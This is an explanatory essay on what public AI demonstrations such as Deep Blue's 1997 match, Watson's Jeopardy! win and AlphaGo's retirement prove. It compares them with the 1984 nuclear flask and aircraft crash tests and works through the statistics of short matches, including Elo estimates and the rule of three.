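# AI demonstrations that ended testing: what they prove and how outsiders could check them

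## A public win as a test and as a show

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have often demonstrated their systems in public contests against leading human experts. In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in New York. Kasparov asked for another match, but IBM declined, and Deep Blue never played one. The score is on record, but it is harder to say what it still proves now that nobody can play the machine again. The same difficulty applies to many later AI results.

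A *showcase* is a public demonstration of an AI system that its developer arranges to persuade an audience. People draw two sorts of conclusion from showcases. A *capability claim* is that a system can do something, such as beat the best human players. A *safety claim* is that a system will not do something harmful, or will do it only rarely. One success is strong evidence for a capability claim but very weak evidence for a safety claim. A system that succeeds once was clearly able to do the task that day, and the remaining doubt is about how reliably it can do so and against which opponents. But if a self-driving car completes one trip without hitting anyone, its passengers still know almost nothing about how often it hits people.

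*Independent testing* means testing by people the developer neither employs nor directs, who choose their own tests and may publish what they find. A champion in an exhibition match only partly fits this definition. He has a strong reason to look for weaknesses, but he plays the games he is offered, under conditions the developer helped set. A *retest* is any further test of the same system after the result that made it famous. A rematch is a retest unless the opponent is a newer system with the same name.

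### Experiments and demonstrations

In a 1988 paper on public experiments, the sociologist of science Harry Collins distinguished experiments from demonstrations, which can look identical to spectators. In an experiment, nobody yet knows the outcome, and other specialists may dispute both the result and how the experimenter got it. In a demonstration, such as a teacher making a liquid change colour in front of a class, the people in charge already know the outcome. They have practised until the procedure works, and they perform it to convince an audience.

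Experiments are messier than demonstrations because of what Collins and Pinch, in *The Golem at Large*, call the experimenter's regress. To know whether someone ran a test properly, one has to know the right result, which is what the test was supposed to reveal. So when a test comes out badly, believers can blame the test and doubters can blame the idea, and the result alone will not settle the dispute. Outsiders rarely see these disputes. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*, Collins remarked that a piece of science looks more decisively right, or wrong, the further one stands from the work.

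An audience can still be useful. Shapin (1984), writing on Robert Boyle's air experiments of the late 1650s and early 1660s, argued that creating a scientific public was one of the main ways Boyle's circle established what was true. But witnesses support a result only to the extent that they can tell what they are seeing, and in Collins's two cases, both from 1984, most of them could not.

### The train and the fuel flask

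On 17 July 1984, a 140-tonne diesel locomotive with three coaches ran into a nuclear fuel flask at about 100 miles an hour on a test track at Old Dalby in Leicestershire. The flask, a 48-tonne steel box of the kind that carried spent fuel across Britain, lay across the track with its lid towards the train and held steel bars in place of fuel. It belonged to the Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB), which ran the power stations the spent fuel came from. According to The Railway Magazine's *When British Railways deliberately crashed a train*, the organisers timed the impact to fit the television news, and protesters who broke through the fence delayed it by about nine minutes.

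The crash wrecked the locomotive and threw the flask about 55 metres, but the flask kept almost all of its internal pressure. More than 300 invited reporters and photographers watched. *Smash Hit! Magnox Lesson for Today* (Tso, Vince and Young, 2007), an engineers' review of the programme, puts the television audience within a day at hundreds of millions. Sir Walter Marshall, the board's chairman, told the cameras that people who were not convinced by this were "not going to be convinced by anything" (quoted in Collins and Pinch's *Crash!*, 2002). The demonstration seems to have worked, as the National Railway Museum's *Operation Smash Hit!* reports that the critics mostly fell silent.

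In *Nuclear Fuel Flask Train Crash* (1984), the brochure and data pack for its guests, the CEGB openly wrote that the crash was "not essentially a scientific or engineering exercise" but a dramatic display of its confidence. The board was answering MPs, trade unionists and local councillors who had worried that the public did not understand the case for the flasks. Its engineers had already worked through the collision with computer calculations and scale models, and the flask had stayed intact without leaking in every model test. The data pack included a timetable of the crash in fractions of a second.

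Few viewers can have realised that the crash, the most frightening thing most people had ever seen happen to a nuclear flask, was milder for the flask than a test it had already passed. International rules required a flask to survive a nine-metre drop onto a target that does not give way, and the board had dropped a full-size flask in public that March. In preliminary calculations, the board put the peak force from a train at about half of the force in that drop. The measured force was lower still. Tso and colleagues give 29 meganewtons for the crash and 75 for the drop, or about 40 per cent. A locomotive crumples as it hits, which reduces the force, and a solid anvil does not.

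Specialists knew of other gaps in the test. The flask was not exposed to fire at Old Dalby, though the rules also required half an hour at 800°C. It was a new forged design that the board was introducing to replace its original flasks, so its survival was weak evidence about the older ones. The board's study of its routes had listed other dangers, including tunnel mouths, rock outcrops and bridges up to 50 metres high. Steel can also fail by cracking from a flaw. Scale models do not reproduce this kind of failure, and one flask's survival does not rule it out in others. Tso and colleagues explain that assurance on this point has to come from testing the material and inspecting each flask for defects.

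Still, the board's safety claim was probably a good one. In the March drop, the full-size flask had behaved much as the half-size and quarter-size models predicted, with peak decelerations of 164, 151 and 156 times gravity respectively, which gave the engineers reason to trust their methods. The board added the crash to persuade people. If Marshall made a mistake, it was presenting the crash as the proof.

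### The aircraft and the fuel that was not supposed to burn

The second case failed in public. When an airliner's fuel tanks tear open at speed, the fuel escapes as a fine mist that burns as a fireball. In the early 1980s the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was working on anti-misting kerosene, a jet fuel with a long-chain polymer added to keep it from forming this mist. According to NASA (2009), the additive had already held back ignition and flame in simulated impacts. The FAA and NASA then planned a full-scale trial, the Controlled Impact Demonstration. On 1 December 1984 a remotely piloted Boeing 720 came down on its belly at Edwards Air Force Base in California, where steel cutters were in place to slice open its wings.

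A huge fireball engulfed the aircraft. Time's *A jet crashes on purpose* reports that Secretary of Transportation Elizabeth Dole was in the crowd and that the test cost $11.8 million. In Air Facts Journal's *Intentionally crashing a Boeing* (2016), a Pan Am representative who had watched through binoculars gave the industry's view that the fire confirmed what the airlines had suspected all along, and said the authorities abandoned the fuel. The airlines also thought the money would do more good preventing crashes than making rare ones survivable.

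To the people who ran the trial, the result was less clear. According to the FAA's *Summary Report--Full-Scale Transport Controlled Impact Demonstration Program* (1987), the aircraft was supposed to land level and straight, so that the cutters would open the fuel tanks but leave the cabin intact. Its speed and rate of descent were close to the target, but it hit the ground pointing about 13 degrees to the left, when the plan allowed an error of one degree. Its left outboard engine touched first, 410 feet short of the mark. The aircraft then slid sideways into the cutters, and one of them smashed into a running engine on the right wing. That engine held fuel that an onboard device had already turned back into something close to ordinary kerosene, because engines could not burn untreated anti-misting fuel. This fuel caught fire along with oil and hydraulic fluid, and more fuel poured onto the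 fire from the broken wing. Other cutters opened the fuselage and let burning fuel inside.

The FAA initially judged that the additive had still given "limited, although still significant, protection". The fire around the fuselage died down within nine seconds and left the paint and markings legible, which the agency credited to the fuel. It blamed the long fire that later gutted the cabin on fuel that had entered through the cuts. Hayduk (1986) wrote in NASA's *Full-Scale Transport Controlled Impact Demonstration* that the crash was much more severe than planned, and that specialists generally did not think it represented the survivable accidents in which the fuel was meant to help.

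This is an example of the experimenter's regress. Those who believed in the fuel could say that the test had gone wrong, and those who doubted it could answer that real aircraft do not crash to plan and that a fuel that works only in an orderly crash is not worth buying. Both replies have force, but they concern different claims. The researchers were right that the trial did not test the fuel under the conditions they had designed it for, but the airlines were also right to ask how often those conditions occur, which the trial could not show. The FAA then sensibly set out to review past accident reports and estimate how many survivable crashes had resembled this one.

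A success would have misled people just as badly. One reader of the Pan Am man's account, who said he had worked in FAA certification at the time, commented that if the aircraft had not burst into flames, the obvious conclusion would have been that the fuel worked. He said the government would then have begun to require the fuel, and to make airlines modify their engines for it, based on a single crash.

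### How testing ends

A match between a program and a champion falls somewhere between Collins's two kinds of event. The opponent is trying to win, so the developer cannot rehearse the result as the CEGB could, and to that extent the match is a real experiment. Kasparov, for example, beat an earlier version of Deep Blue in 1996. But the developer has a large say in the conditions and decides when to hold the match and, most importantly, whether to hold another.

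Neither of the 1984 crashes could be repeated. The engineers at Old Dalby knew that everything had to work the first time, and Hayduk called the aircraft trial a once-in-a-lifetime test. The claims behind the crashes could still be tested, because engineers could drop more flasks and the FAA planned to recreate the crash conditions in laboratory and field tests. An AI program, by contrast, is undamaged by its match, and its owner could usually run it again the next day. If testing ends, it is because someone stopped it or let the staff and hardware move on to other work.

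That has happened in four ways:

- The developer retires the system, as Google DeepMind did with its Go program AlphaGo in 2017.
- The two sides never play a rematch, as with Deep Blue.
- The developer lets the public in only briefly. OpenAI opened its system for the team video game Dota 2 to all comers for a few days in 2019.
- The developer never releases the system that produced the result, and the public gets a different one or none.

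These cases overlap, since IBM's refusal of a rematch was effectively also a retirement. They also leave outsiders with different evidence. When a game-playing system is retired, anyone can study the records of its games, but no one can add new ones. A few days of open play can produce thousands of games, but that may be too little time for players to notice a weakness, work out how to exploit it and come back. If a system is unreleased, outsiders may have only the answers its developer chose to publish.

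Developers often have respectable reasons for ending testing. A large system is expensive to keep running, and a research team that has reached its goal will want to move on to the next one. Some models may be dangerous in the wrong hands, which is a reason to limit who can use them even if that means less scrutiny. So the end of testing is not in itself a sign that a developer has something to hide, but it does leave any doubts about the demonstration largely unresolved.

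### Checking a claim against the record

An outsider who cannot run a new test can still compare the claim with the test that was already run. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University guide for policymakers, gives three questions for this comparison: what exactly is the claim, what did the test cover, and do the two match?

How much a test result proves depends on the exact claim it is meant to support. The guide distinguishes qualities a test can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, from abstract ones it can measure only indirectly, such as intelligence. High marks in a mathematics test are decent evidence that a model will serve as a calculator but poor evidence that it is intelligent. To judge whether a result supports a claim, the guide suggests considering whether the test covered all the relevant cases, whether its results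 agree with an established measure, whether it measured the quality in question rather than something like test-taking skill, whether the result carries over to other settings, and what happens when people act on it.

Salaudeen and colleagues use GPQA to examine three claims that a high score might support. GPQA is a set of 448 graduate-level science questions on which even experts with doctorates score only about 65 per cent. A high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer specialised multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The claim that it can answer graduate-level questions across the sciences needs more evidence, because GPQA covers three subjects in one format. The claim that it can reason in general at graduate level gets very little support, because GPQA doesn't test whether the skill carries over to areas such as logic puzzles or philosophy.

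The method has limits. The authors call their own scoring of GPQA subjective, and two careful readers could well grade the same evidence differently. A poor match also does not make a claim false. The Old Dalby crash was weak evidence that nuclear flasks were safe, but the drop tests and the models were much stronger evidence, so anyone who looked only at the crash would have judged the flasks too harshly.

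The record of the 1997 match fully supports the claim that Deep Blue could beat Kasparov over six games in the form both were in that May. It gives some support to the claim that Deep Blue was the stronger player, though six games are not many. It gives almost no support to the claim that a machine had matched human intelligence. Collins noted in the Physics Today interview that distance in time has the same effect as distance from the laboratory, and that classic experiments were rarely as clear-cut as they look now. Although the evidence is still six games against one player, people may likewise make larger claims about the match as the years pass.

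## Retired after winning: Deep Blue, Watson and AlphaGo

After Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the world chess champion, IBM refused him another match. But when the machine's chief designer tried to arrange one in 1999, Kasparov's side turned him down. The machine also seems to have stayed in use for some years, although the usual story is that IBM took it apart before anyone could examine it.

### From Philadelphia to New York

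Kasparov first played Deep Blue over six games in Philadelphia in February 1996. He lost the opening game, the first time a reigning world champion had lost to a computer under tournament conditions, then won three games and drew two to take the match 4–2. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, wrote that Kasparov had studied the program's play during the match and found weaknesses, and that most observers expected him to dominate even more if the match had gone on.

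IBM's team saw it much the same way. In Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, the team's leader, C. J. Tan, said Kasparov had learned the machine's strengths and weaknesses and had changed his style to suit. A public match also gave the team grandmaster play at its best, which it could not easily get in private. Joe Hoane, one of the programmers, said that grandmasters held back their best play unless they stood to win money.

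For the second match IBM doubled the machine's speed, to about 200 million positions a second, and hired the American grandmaster Joel Benjamin full time. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chess chips, described Benjamin's work in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005). Benjamin played the machine every day and could take back his moves and try others until he found the reply that exposed the machine's bad decision. The team then adjusted the evaluation function, the formula that scores each position, to correct the fault.

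One of these corrections concerned files, the columns of the board. Textbooks advise putting rooks on a file with no pawns in the way, but this often just leads to an exchange of rooks. Benjamin showed the team that it can be better to line up the pieces behind a pawn and wait for the best moment to open the file. Hsu built a bonus for this into the hardware. He thought it had a large effect in the second game of the new match, when Kasparov had to defend for hours against a file that Deep Blue could open at any time.

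Benjamin's sessions were serious testing, but he worked for IBM. Kasparov asked to see the machine's recent games, and IBM refused, though his own games were public and a smaller version called Deep Blue Junior had toured the country playing exhibitions. He prepared by studying commercial chess programs. By his own account, he followed the conventional wisdom for beating computers, which was to play slowly, avoid early fights and wait for the machine to make positional mistakes. The strategy worked only in the first game.

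The second match took place in New York from 3 to 11 May 1997. Kasparov won the first game, lost the second and drew the next three. In the sixth, his seventh move allowed a well-known knight sacrifice, which Deep Blue played. Kasparov resigned after 19 moves and lost the match 3½–2½.

Schaeffer and Plaat thought Kasparov had played two moves of that last game in the wrong order. Kasparov later said he had done it on purpose. In a remark quoted in the Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, he said he had expected Deep Blue to retreat, because machines did not give up a piece for a pawn without a concrete gain in sight. When it took the pawn at once, he concluded that IBM's grandmasters had put the move into its library of prepared openings. Hsu also believed Kasparov's choice was a gamble, and not a foolish one. An international master later tried the same line on the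 commercial programs and beat them all, and Hsu thought even the 1996 Deep Blue would have lost. The 1997 machine gave much more weight to an exposed king than the 1996 version had. When the team checked the position about two months before the match, the program scored it as favourable despite the lost piece.

If Kasparov and Hsu are right about the gamble, the sixth game was a sensible test of a known weakness in chess programs, and Deep Blue passed it. The result doesn't show whether Deep Blue calculated the move itself or took it from its opening library. Finding out would have required running the machine again from the same position with the library switched off.

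### The second game and the logs

Kasparov's suspicions centred on the second game. On its 37th move, Deep Blue passed up a chance to win pawns with its queen and instead played a quiet bishop move that left Kasparov, playing Black, with no counterplay. He said only the best players in the world could find such a move. Yet a few moves later the machine allowed him to force a draw by perpetual check, which he considered easy to see. He missed the draw himself and resigned, and his team told him about it the next day. He could not understand how the same machine could find the bishop move and overlook the draw, and he publicly suggested that people might have been choosing its moves, which IBM denied.

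Schaeffer and Plaat offered an ordinary explanation. Deep Blue had first rated the queen move highest, but the move's score fell as it searched further, because Black would get good play in return for the lost material. It spent about 15 minutes on the decision instead of its usual three and chose the bishop move, which kept the gains without the drawbacks. The machine could search deep enough to find all of this, but the drawing line went slightly beyond that depth, so a chess programmer would see no contradiction between the brilliant move and the blunder.

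This explanation is persuasive, but the figures that would confirm it were in the machine's logs. *Deep Blue Defeats Kasparov in Game 2*, a news report from the end of the match, says IBM officials agreed on the Saturday to give a copy to a neutral party, but said after the final game that they would not release the logs to Kasparov or the public. Tan said parts might eventually appear in scientific journals. Kasparov was still asking for complete printouts later that month. According to ChessBase's *Komodo 8*, IBM published the full logs on its website in 2000, in a raw version and a readable one showing the search depth, number of positions examined, score and main line for each move.

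Without the logs, even experts could badly misread what the machine had done. Near the end of the first game, a bug caused Deep Blue to play an odd move that surprised Kasparov's team. According to a Slashdot review of Hsu's memoir, the team spent the night trying to explain the move and decided Deep Blue must have calculated that the alternative led to a very distant checkmate.

The published logs give no good reason to believe the accusation, and Kasparov said in 2016 that his respect for the Deep Blue team had grown after he went back over the match for a book. But IBM released the logs three years later, which makes them weaker evidence than a copy sealed on the night. A doubter can still say that IBM edited them, though nothing suggests that it did. Rerunning the machine from the disputed position would have been a better check, but still an imperfect one, because a search divided among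 hundreds of chips may not run exactly the same way twice.

IBM was both Kasparov's opponent and the sponsor of the 1997 match, so it paid all the people there who were supposed to be impartial, as Schaeffer and Plaat pointed out. They did not doubt the officials' integrity, and they noted that the arrangement had not bothered Kasparov in 1996, when he won.

### The match that nobody played

Within weeks Kasparov publicly challenged IBM to ten games over 20 days that autumn. He asked that Deep Blue first play ten games against a neutral player or another computer, with his representative present, and that he be given the logs. He also wanted IBM to step down as organiser, and he offered to let the winner take all the prize money.

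The prize terms would not have affected the evidence, but the other conditions would have improved it. There would have been more games, the challenger could have studied the system beforehand, and someone other than its owner would have run the event. These conditions also suited Kasparov, who wanted a summer to rest and prepare.

By October IBM had said no. Keene (1997), in *Blue funk*, a chess column in The Spectator, quoted a spokesperson as saying, "We've climbed Mount Everest, and now it's time to move on." HackerNoon's *Machines That Play (Post Deep Blue)* quotes Murray Campbell, another of the machine's designers, as later saying that the team had achieved its goal and wanted to work on other things.

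Keene also reported that IBM had given the machine new work analysing data on finance, investment and medicine, which is hard to reconcile with the story that IBM dismantled it immediately. IBM's own history, *Deep Blue*, goes straight from the victory to the machine's retirement at the Smithsonian, but that move came later. An article in the Dutch trade magazine Computable, which also looks back on IBM's spending in 2000, described the move as upcoming and said that only one of the two cabinets would go on display there. Hsu's memoir, *Behind Deep Blue* (2002), is usually cited for the claim that the machine remained in operation for several years. That does not mean it could have played Kasparov at short notice, because the machine was a general-purpose IBM supercomputer with chess chips added, and it could analyse financial data without a chess team to look after it.

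Hsu left IBM in October 1999. Scott Gasch heard him speak at Microsoft that month and posted notes on a computer chess forum, where Cummings (1999) quoted them in a reply. According to the notes, Hsu had IBM's permission to build on the Deep Blue chip. He hoped to put a single improved chip on a card for an ordinary PC and play Kasparov in 2001 or 2002, and he thought he had a better than even chance of winning.

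Hsu described what happened next in an open letter published in January 2000. *Awaiting foreign flavours* (Quah, 2000), a Malaysian chess column, covers the letter at length. Hsu wrote that he had spent a small personal fortune on the rights to the chip, officially to sell it but really because he felt the team owed Kasparov a match. Late in 1999 he asked Kasparov's agent, Owen Williams, whether the challenge was serious and whether Kasparov would put his world title at stake. Williams ruled out a title match and was noncommittal about the rest. After many more emails, Hsu asked whether he could assume that Kasparov was no longer interested. Williams replied that Kasparov "does not want to be involved in any way", and Hsu gave up.

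This is Hsu's account, and he admitted that he did not know Kasparov's reasons. In some later accounts, it was Hsu who declined the match. If his letter is accurate, Kasparov's side had good reason to be cautious, because in October Hsu had not started building the new machine and was still looking for backers. In any case, the match would not have retested the system that won in New York, because the new machine would have used a redesigned chip in a PC with new software. A Kasparov victory would therefore have left the 1997 result as uncertain as before.

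In an essay for The New York Review of Books, Kasparov (2010) blamed IBM for the lack of a rematch, saying the company had got the publicity it wanted and quickly shut the project down. His account describes 1997 fairly but leaves out part of the rematch's history.

### Other programs settle the larger question

Schaeffer and Plaat did not think the 1997 match had shown that a computer was better than the best humans. They thought Kasparov had played better chess than Deep Blue but failed to convert his chances. They also complained that IBM had bought its match with the champion, whereas a human challenger would have had to beat other leading players first. They suggested that Anatoly Karpov, the previous champion, might give Deep Blue trouble with his positional style, but Deep Blue never faced him or any other top player in a comparable match.

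Other programs did. Between 2002 and 2006 leading grandmasters played a series of matches against them:

| Match | Date | Score (human first) |
|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Kramnik v Deep Fritz | October 2002 | 4–4 |
| Garry Kasparov v Deep Junior | January–February 2003 | 3–3 |
| Garry Kasparov v X3D Fritz | November 2003 | 2–2 |
| Michael Adams v Hydra | June 2005 | ½–5½ |
| Vladimir Kramnik v Deep Fritz | November–December 2006 | 2–4 |

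Five years after Deep Blue's victory, the best players could still hold good programs to a draw. This makes the doubts of 1997 look reasonable, although these were different programs and most ran on far less powerful hardware. Little doubt remained by 2006, when Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Kramnik, without losing a game, though he helped by overlooking a checkmate in one move. Deep Fritz examined about 8 million positions a second, a twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's rate, but searched more selectively.

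These matches also addressed several of Kasparov's complaints. FIDE's *New York Sports Commission Endorses Man vs Machine* (2003) announced the Deep Junior match as a championship approved by chess's governing body. Before the 2006 match, Kramnik received a copy of Deep Fritz to practise against, and the rules barred its programmers from changing it during the match, apart from limited updates to its openings. The Deep Blue team had been free to modify its machine between games, so Kasparov may have faced a slightly different opponent from game to game.

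Since Fritz and Junior were commercial products, people who doubted the results could buy a version and try it at home. By 2010, Kasparov wrote, a $50 program would crush most grandmasters, and he had come to see computer superiority in chess as inevitable. The claim that machines could outplay the best humans no longer depended on Deep Blue, though no one tested again whether Deep Blue itself was stronger than Kasparov in 1997.

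### Watson goes from the quiz show to the cancer clinic

In February 2011, IBM's question-answering system Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the greatest champions of the American television quiz show *Jeopardy!*, over two games. Watson finished with $77,147 to Jennings's $24,000 and Rutter's $21,600, and won the $1 million first prize. In a well-known mistake, it answered "Toronto" to a clue that asked for an American city. It lost only $947 because it calculated a confidence level for each answer and had bet little on this one.

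IBM used Watson's win to launch a business, whereas it had presented Deep Blue's as the end of a project. The day after the last broadcast, IBM announced a partnership with the speech-recognition company Nuance to bring Watson's technology into health care. Its best-known medical product was Watson for Oncology, which doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York helped to train. A doctor entered a patient's details, and the software sorted possible treatments into three groups: recommended, worth considering and to be avoided.

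Watson's quiz win was poor evidence that it could recommend cancer treatments. A *Jeopardy!* clue has one correct answer, which is usually written down somewhere, and a mistake costs the player money. With cancer, specialists often disagree about the best treatment, and the measure of a recommendation is what happens to the patient.

Much of the research on Watson for Oncology measured how often the software agreed with doctors. Somashekhar and colleagues reported in 2018 that in 93 per cent of 638 breast cancer cases at a hospital in Bengaluru, India, the hospital's specialists had chosen a treatment that Watson recommended or listed for consideration. In 2019, Zhou and colleagues compared Watson with clinical practice in China and found high agreement for ovarian cancer but only 12 per cent for stomach cancer, where Chinese doctors used different drugs. Neither figure measures whether patients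 did better. Software that usually agrees with doctors may add nothing to what they already know, and when it often disagrees, the reason may be local medicine more than bad advice.

Reporting by the health news site STAT was more damaging. In 2017, STAT found that IBM had published no research showing how the product affected patients, and that some doctors abroad thought its advice was too American. In 2018, STAT obtained internal IBM documents that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" and attributed them to training on a small number of invented cases. In one example, the software recommended a drug that can cause serious haemorrhage for a lung cancer patient with severe bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed this example came from testing and did not involve a real patient, and IBM said it had kept improving the software in response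 to feedback.

A separate Watson project at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas cost about $62 million and never went into use with patients. The university's auditors examined the project's contracts and spending and expressly gave no opinion on whether the system worked, although critics often cite the audit as proof that Watson failed there. In 2022 IBM sold its health data business to an investment firm, which renamed it Merative.

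Hospitals could at least try Watson for Oncology on their own cases. Doing so revealed its limits within a few years, which another *Jeopardy!* match would not have done.

### AlphaGo stops at the top

AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind to play the board game Go, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Lee won the fourth game with an unexpected move in the middle of the board, after which the program played badly. DeepMind then built a stronger version, which won 60 straight games against professionals online in late 2016 and early 2017. In May 2017 it played Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, at Wuzhen in China. AlphaGo won the first game by half a point, the smallest possible margin, and the match 3–0.

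On the last day of the event, DeepMind announced that AlphaGo would play no more matches. *AlphaGo's next move* (DeepMind, 2017) called the event "the highest possible pinnacle for AlphaGo as a competitive program" and said the research team would turn to harder problems, such as finding cures for diseases, saving energy and inventing new materials. Morris (2017) wrote in *Google's AlphaGo A.I. Retires After Dominating Humanity's Best Players* that AlphaGo had little left to prove.

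After retiring AlphaGo, DeepMind published 50 games that it had played against itself, releasing ten a day, and promised a last scientific paper and a teaching tool. Professionals were delighted with the games. Shi Yue, a former world champion, said they were like games he imagined from far in the future. The paper appeared that October and described AlphaGo Zero, a newer version that learned without human games and won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee. The teaching tool followed in December and gave AlphaGo's estimated winning chances for about 6,000 opening sequences.

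All of this was generous compared with Deep Blue's logs, and it was useful for learning Go and building new programs. DeepMind said it hoped other developers would use its methods to make strong programs, and they did. But it released neither the program nor the trained network, so none of this material let anyone play AlphaGo. The 50 games are especially poor for finding faults because AlphaGo played both sides. If it had a blind spot, its opponent shared it and was unlikely to exploit it.

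Lee's one win showed that such faults were possible. DeepMind's improvements may well have removed that weakness, and the 60 wins and the match with Ke Jie are good evidence that the newer version was hard to beat in ordinary play. Those games do not show whether Ke or anyone else could have found a way to confuse it, given months to look. Researchers later found serious weaknesses in other Go programs built on similar ideas, but nobody outside DeepMind can try the same methods on AlphaGo.

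The record of a game shows what a system did against the opponent it faced. Chess analysts with modern programs can find both sides' mistakes in Deep Blue's six games and check the logs against the moves. In some respects, they can now judge the match better than the players could at the time. But they cannot change one of Kasparov's moves and see how Deep Blue would have replied, because that requires a system that still runs. Benjamin did this every day when he was looking for the machine's weaknesses, taking back his moves and trying others.

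### Good reasons to stop, and what they leave out

Both companies said they had reached their goal, and by their own standards they had. IBM's team wanted to beat the world champion in a match, and DeepMind's had beaten the best player available. A research group has no duty to keep defending a title. But the public drew larger conclusions from these wins than the teams had set out to prove, and further games would have tested those conclusions.

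Cost was a consideration for IBM, but the likely return from another match probably mattered more. Deep Blue was a supercomputer with custom chips, Kasparov complained that dozens of people attended to it, and the prize fund in 1997 was $1.1 million. But Schaeffer and Plaat report that IBM itself valued the free publicity from that match at $500 million, so the price of another one can hardly have decided the matter. Hsu said in 2005 that the press regarded the contest as "a done deal" and would have found a new match less interesting. Another victory would have brought IBM less attention than the first, and a defeat would have detracted from the first win. This is a normal commercial reason to stop, but it has no bearing on whether the evidence was already sufficient.

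The cost argument is weaker for AlphaGo, which by 2017 ran on a single machine with four of Google's own AI chips. Running a public version would still have taken some staff time, but it would have been cheap compared with creating the program.

The best argument for retiring these systems is that the staff had more valuable things to do. That argument has held up well for DeepMind, where two researchers received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a later program that predicts the shapes of proteins. IBM put $100 million into a new supercomputer in 2000, according to Computable.

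But a company can move its researchers to other work and still leave outsiders something to test. DeepMind could have given a copy of AlphaGo to a university or a Go association, though it would have had to trust the recipient with valuable technology. Deep Blue's hardware would have made this harder for IBM. IBM may also have had a fair reason to keep the logs private in May 1997, when a rematch was still possible and the logs might have helped Kasparov prepare. That reason no longer applied by October, when IBM retired the machine from chess, but the logs stayed private until 2000. The day before the last game, IBM officials had agreed to lodge a copy with a neutral party. Doing so would have taken almost no work and would not have committed IBM to playing again.

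## How much a short match can show

The logs could have helped settle whether Deep Blue chose its own moves, but not whether it was a stronger player than Kasparov. Six games show surprisingly little about which player is stronger. How much they show also depends on who decided when to stop playing and on the playing conditions.

### From six games to a rating

Chess players compare strength by *Elo rating*, a scale on which the difference between two players predicts their average score against each other. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If D is the first player's rating minus the second's, the first player's expected score per game, E, is:

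E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5 per game, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 0.76. The formula does not determine how many games are drawn, as Lichess's *Winning Probabilities in Chess* notes. A player can average 0.76 by winning about three games in four and losing the rest, or by winning about half and drawing the rest.

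To estimate a rating difference from a result, one turns the formula round:

D = 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E))

Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½ to 2½ in 1997, a ratio of 1.4. The base-10 logarithm of 1.4 is 0.146, and multiplying that by 400 gives the difference in Elo ratings. So the best single estimate from the match is that Deep Blue was about 58 Elo points stronger.

Deep Blue's lead over Kasparov was small. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* estimates from a database of tournament games that having the white pieces gives an advantage of about 35 rating points. Deep Blue and Kasparov each had White three times, so neither gained overall, but White won all three decisive games.

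A rough 95 per cent interval shows how far luck could have moved the estimate:

1. Deep Blue's scores in the six games were 0, 1, ½, ½, ½ and 1, with an average of 0.583.
2. The standard deviation of these scores, a measure of how far single games fall from the average, is 0.344.
3. Dividing by the square root of 6 gives a standard error of 0.140, which is the typical error in an average of six such games.
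4. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the average gives a range from 0.308 to 0.858.
5. Converting both ends to ratings gives a range from about 140 points behind Kasparov to about 310 ahead.

Schaeffer and Plaat give Kasparov's rating at the time as 2820, his highest up to then. On that scale, Deep Blue's rating could have been anywhere from 2680, the level of a strong grandmaster clearly weaker than Kasparov, to 3130, far above any human.

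Even this range is probably too narrow. The method works best with large samples, and a stricter version for small ones (Student's t) widens the range to run from roughly 250 points behind to 660 ahead. Both versions also assume that one game does not affect the next. Kasparov wrote afterwards that the second game "left a scar in my memory" and spoiled his concentration for the rest of the match. If so, the six games provide less evidence than six independent games would.

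If Kasparov had found the draw he missed in the second game and the other results had been the same, the match would have ended 3–3 and the estimated lead would have been zero instead of 58 points.

More games would have narrowed the range only slowly, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of games. If Deep Blue had kept the same proportions of wins, draws and losses, it would have needed about 65 games to push the bottom of the range above zero. The ten games that Kasparov asked for in his challenge would have cut the margin on the average score from about ±27 percentage points to about ±21.

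### Winning every game

This method fails when one side wins every game. The scores then have no spread, so the calculated margin of error is zero, which can't be right after only three games. It is better to ask how low the winner's true chance of winning each game could be before the result became very surprising.

AlphaGo beat Ke Jie 3–0. If its true chance of winning each game was p, its chance of winning all three was p × p × p. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking the cube root gives p = 0.37, so a program that won only 37 per cent of its games against Ke would still sweep a three-game match about one time in 20. Go games almost never end in draws, so Ke would win nearly all the other games. The three games alone therefore cannot rule out, at the usual 95 per cent level, that Ke was the better player.

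Few people judged AlphaGo's strength from a short match alone, because they had also seen it win 60 straight online games against professionals, most of them under the name Master. A player with a 95.1 per cent chance of winning each game would win 60 in a row only 5 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent confidence, the lower bound on AlphaGo's win rate against those opponents is therefore about 95 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of more than 500 Elo points.

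Three of the 60 online wins were against Ke. Counting them with the match gives six wins out of six against him, which raises the lower bound from 37 to 61 per cent. But all except one of the online games allowed only about 20 or 30 seconds for most moves, which probably hurts a human more than a program. The online games and the match together make a much better case than either does alone, because there were many online games and the three match games were full-length.

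The same arithmetic applies to failures. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, its chance of getting through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 0.05 gives p close to 3/n, so after n trials and no failures, one can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The limit is 5 per cent after 60 games without a loss, one in 100 if 300 randomly chosen parachutes all open, and one in 500 if 1,500 patients take a drug without a bad reaction.

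The approximation is good when n is above about 30. For very small samples, one has to solve the equation exactly, and the results rule out very little. After one safe trip in a self-driving car, for example, the upper limit on the chance of a crash per trip is 95 per cent.

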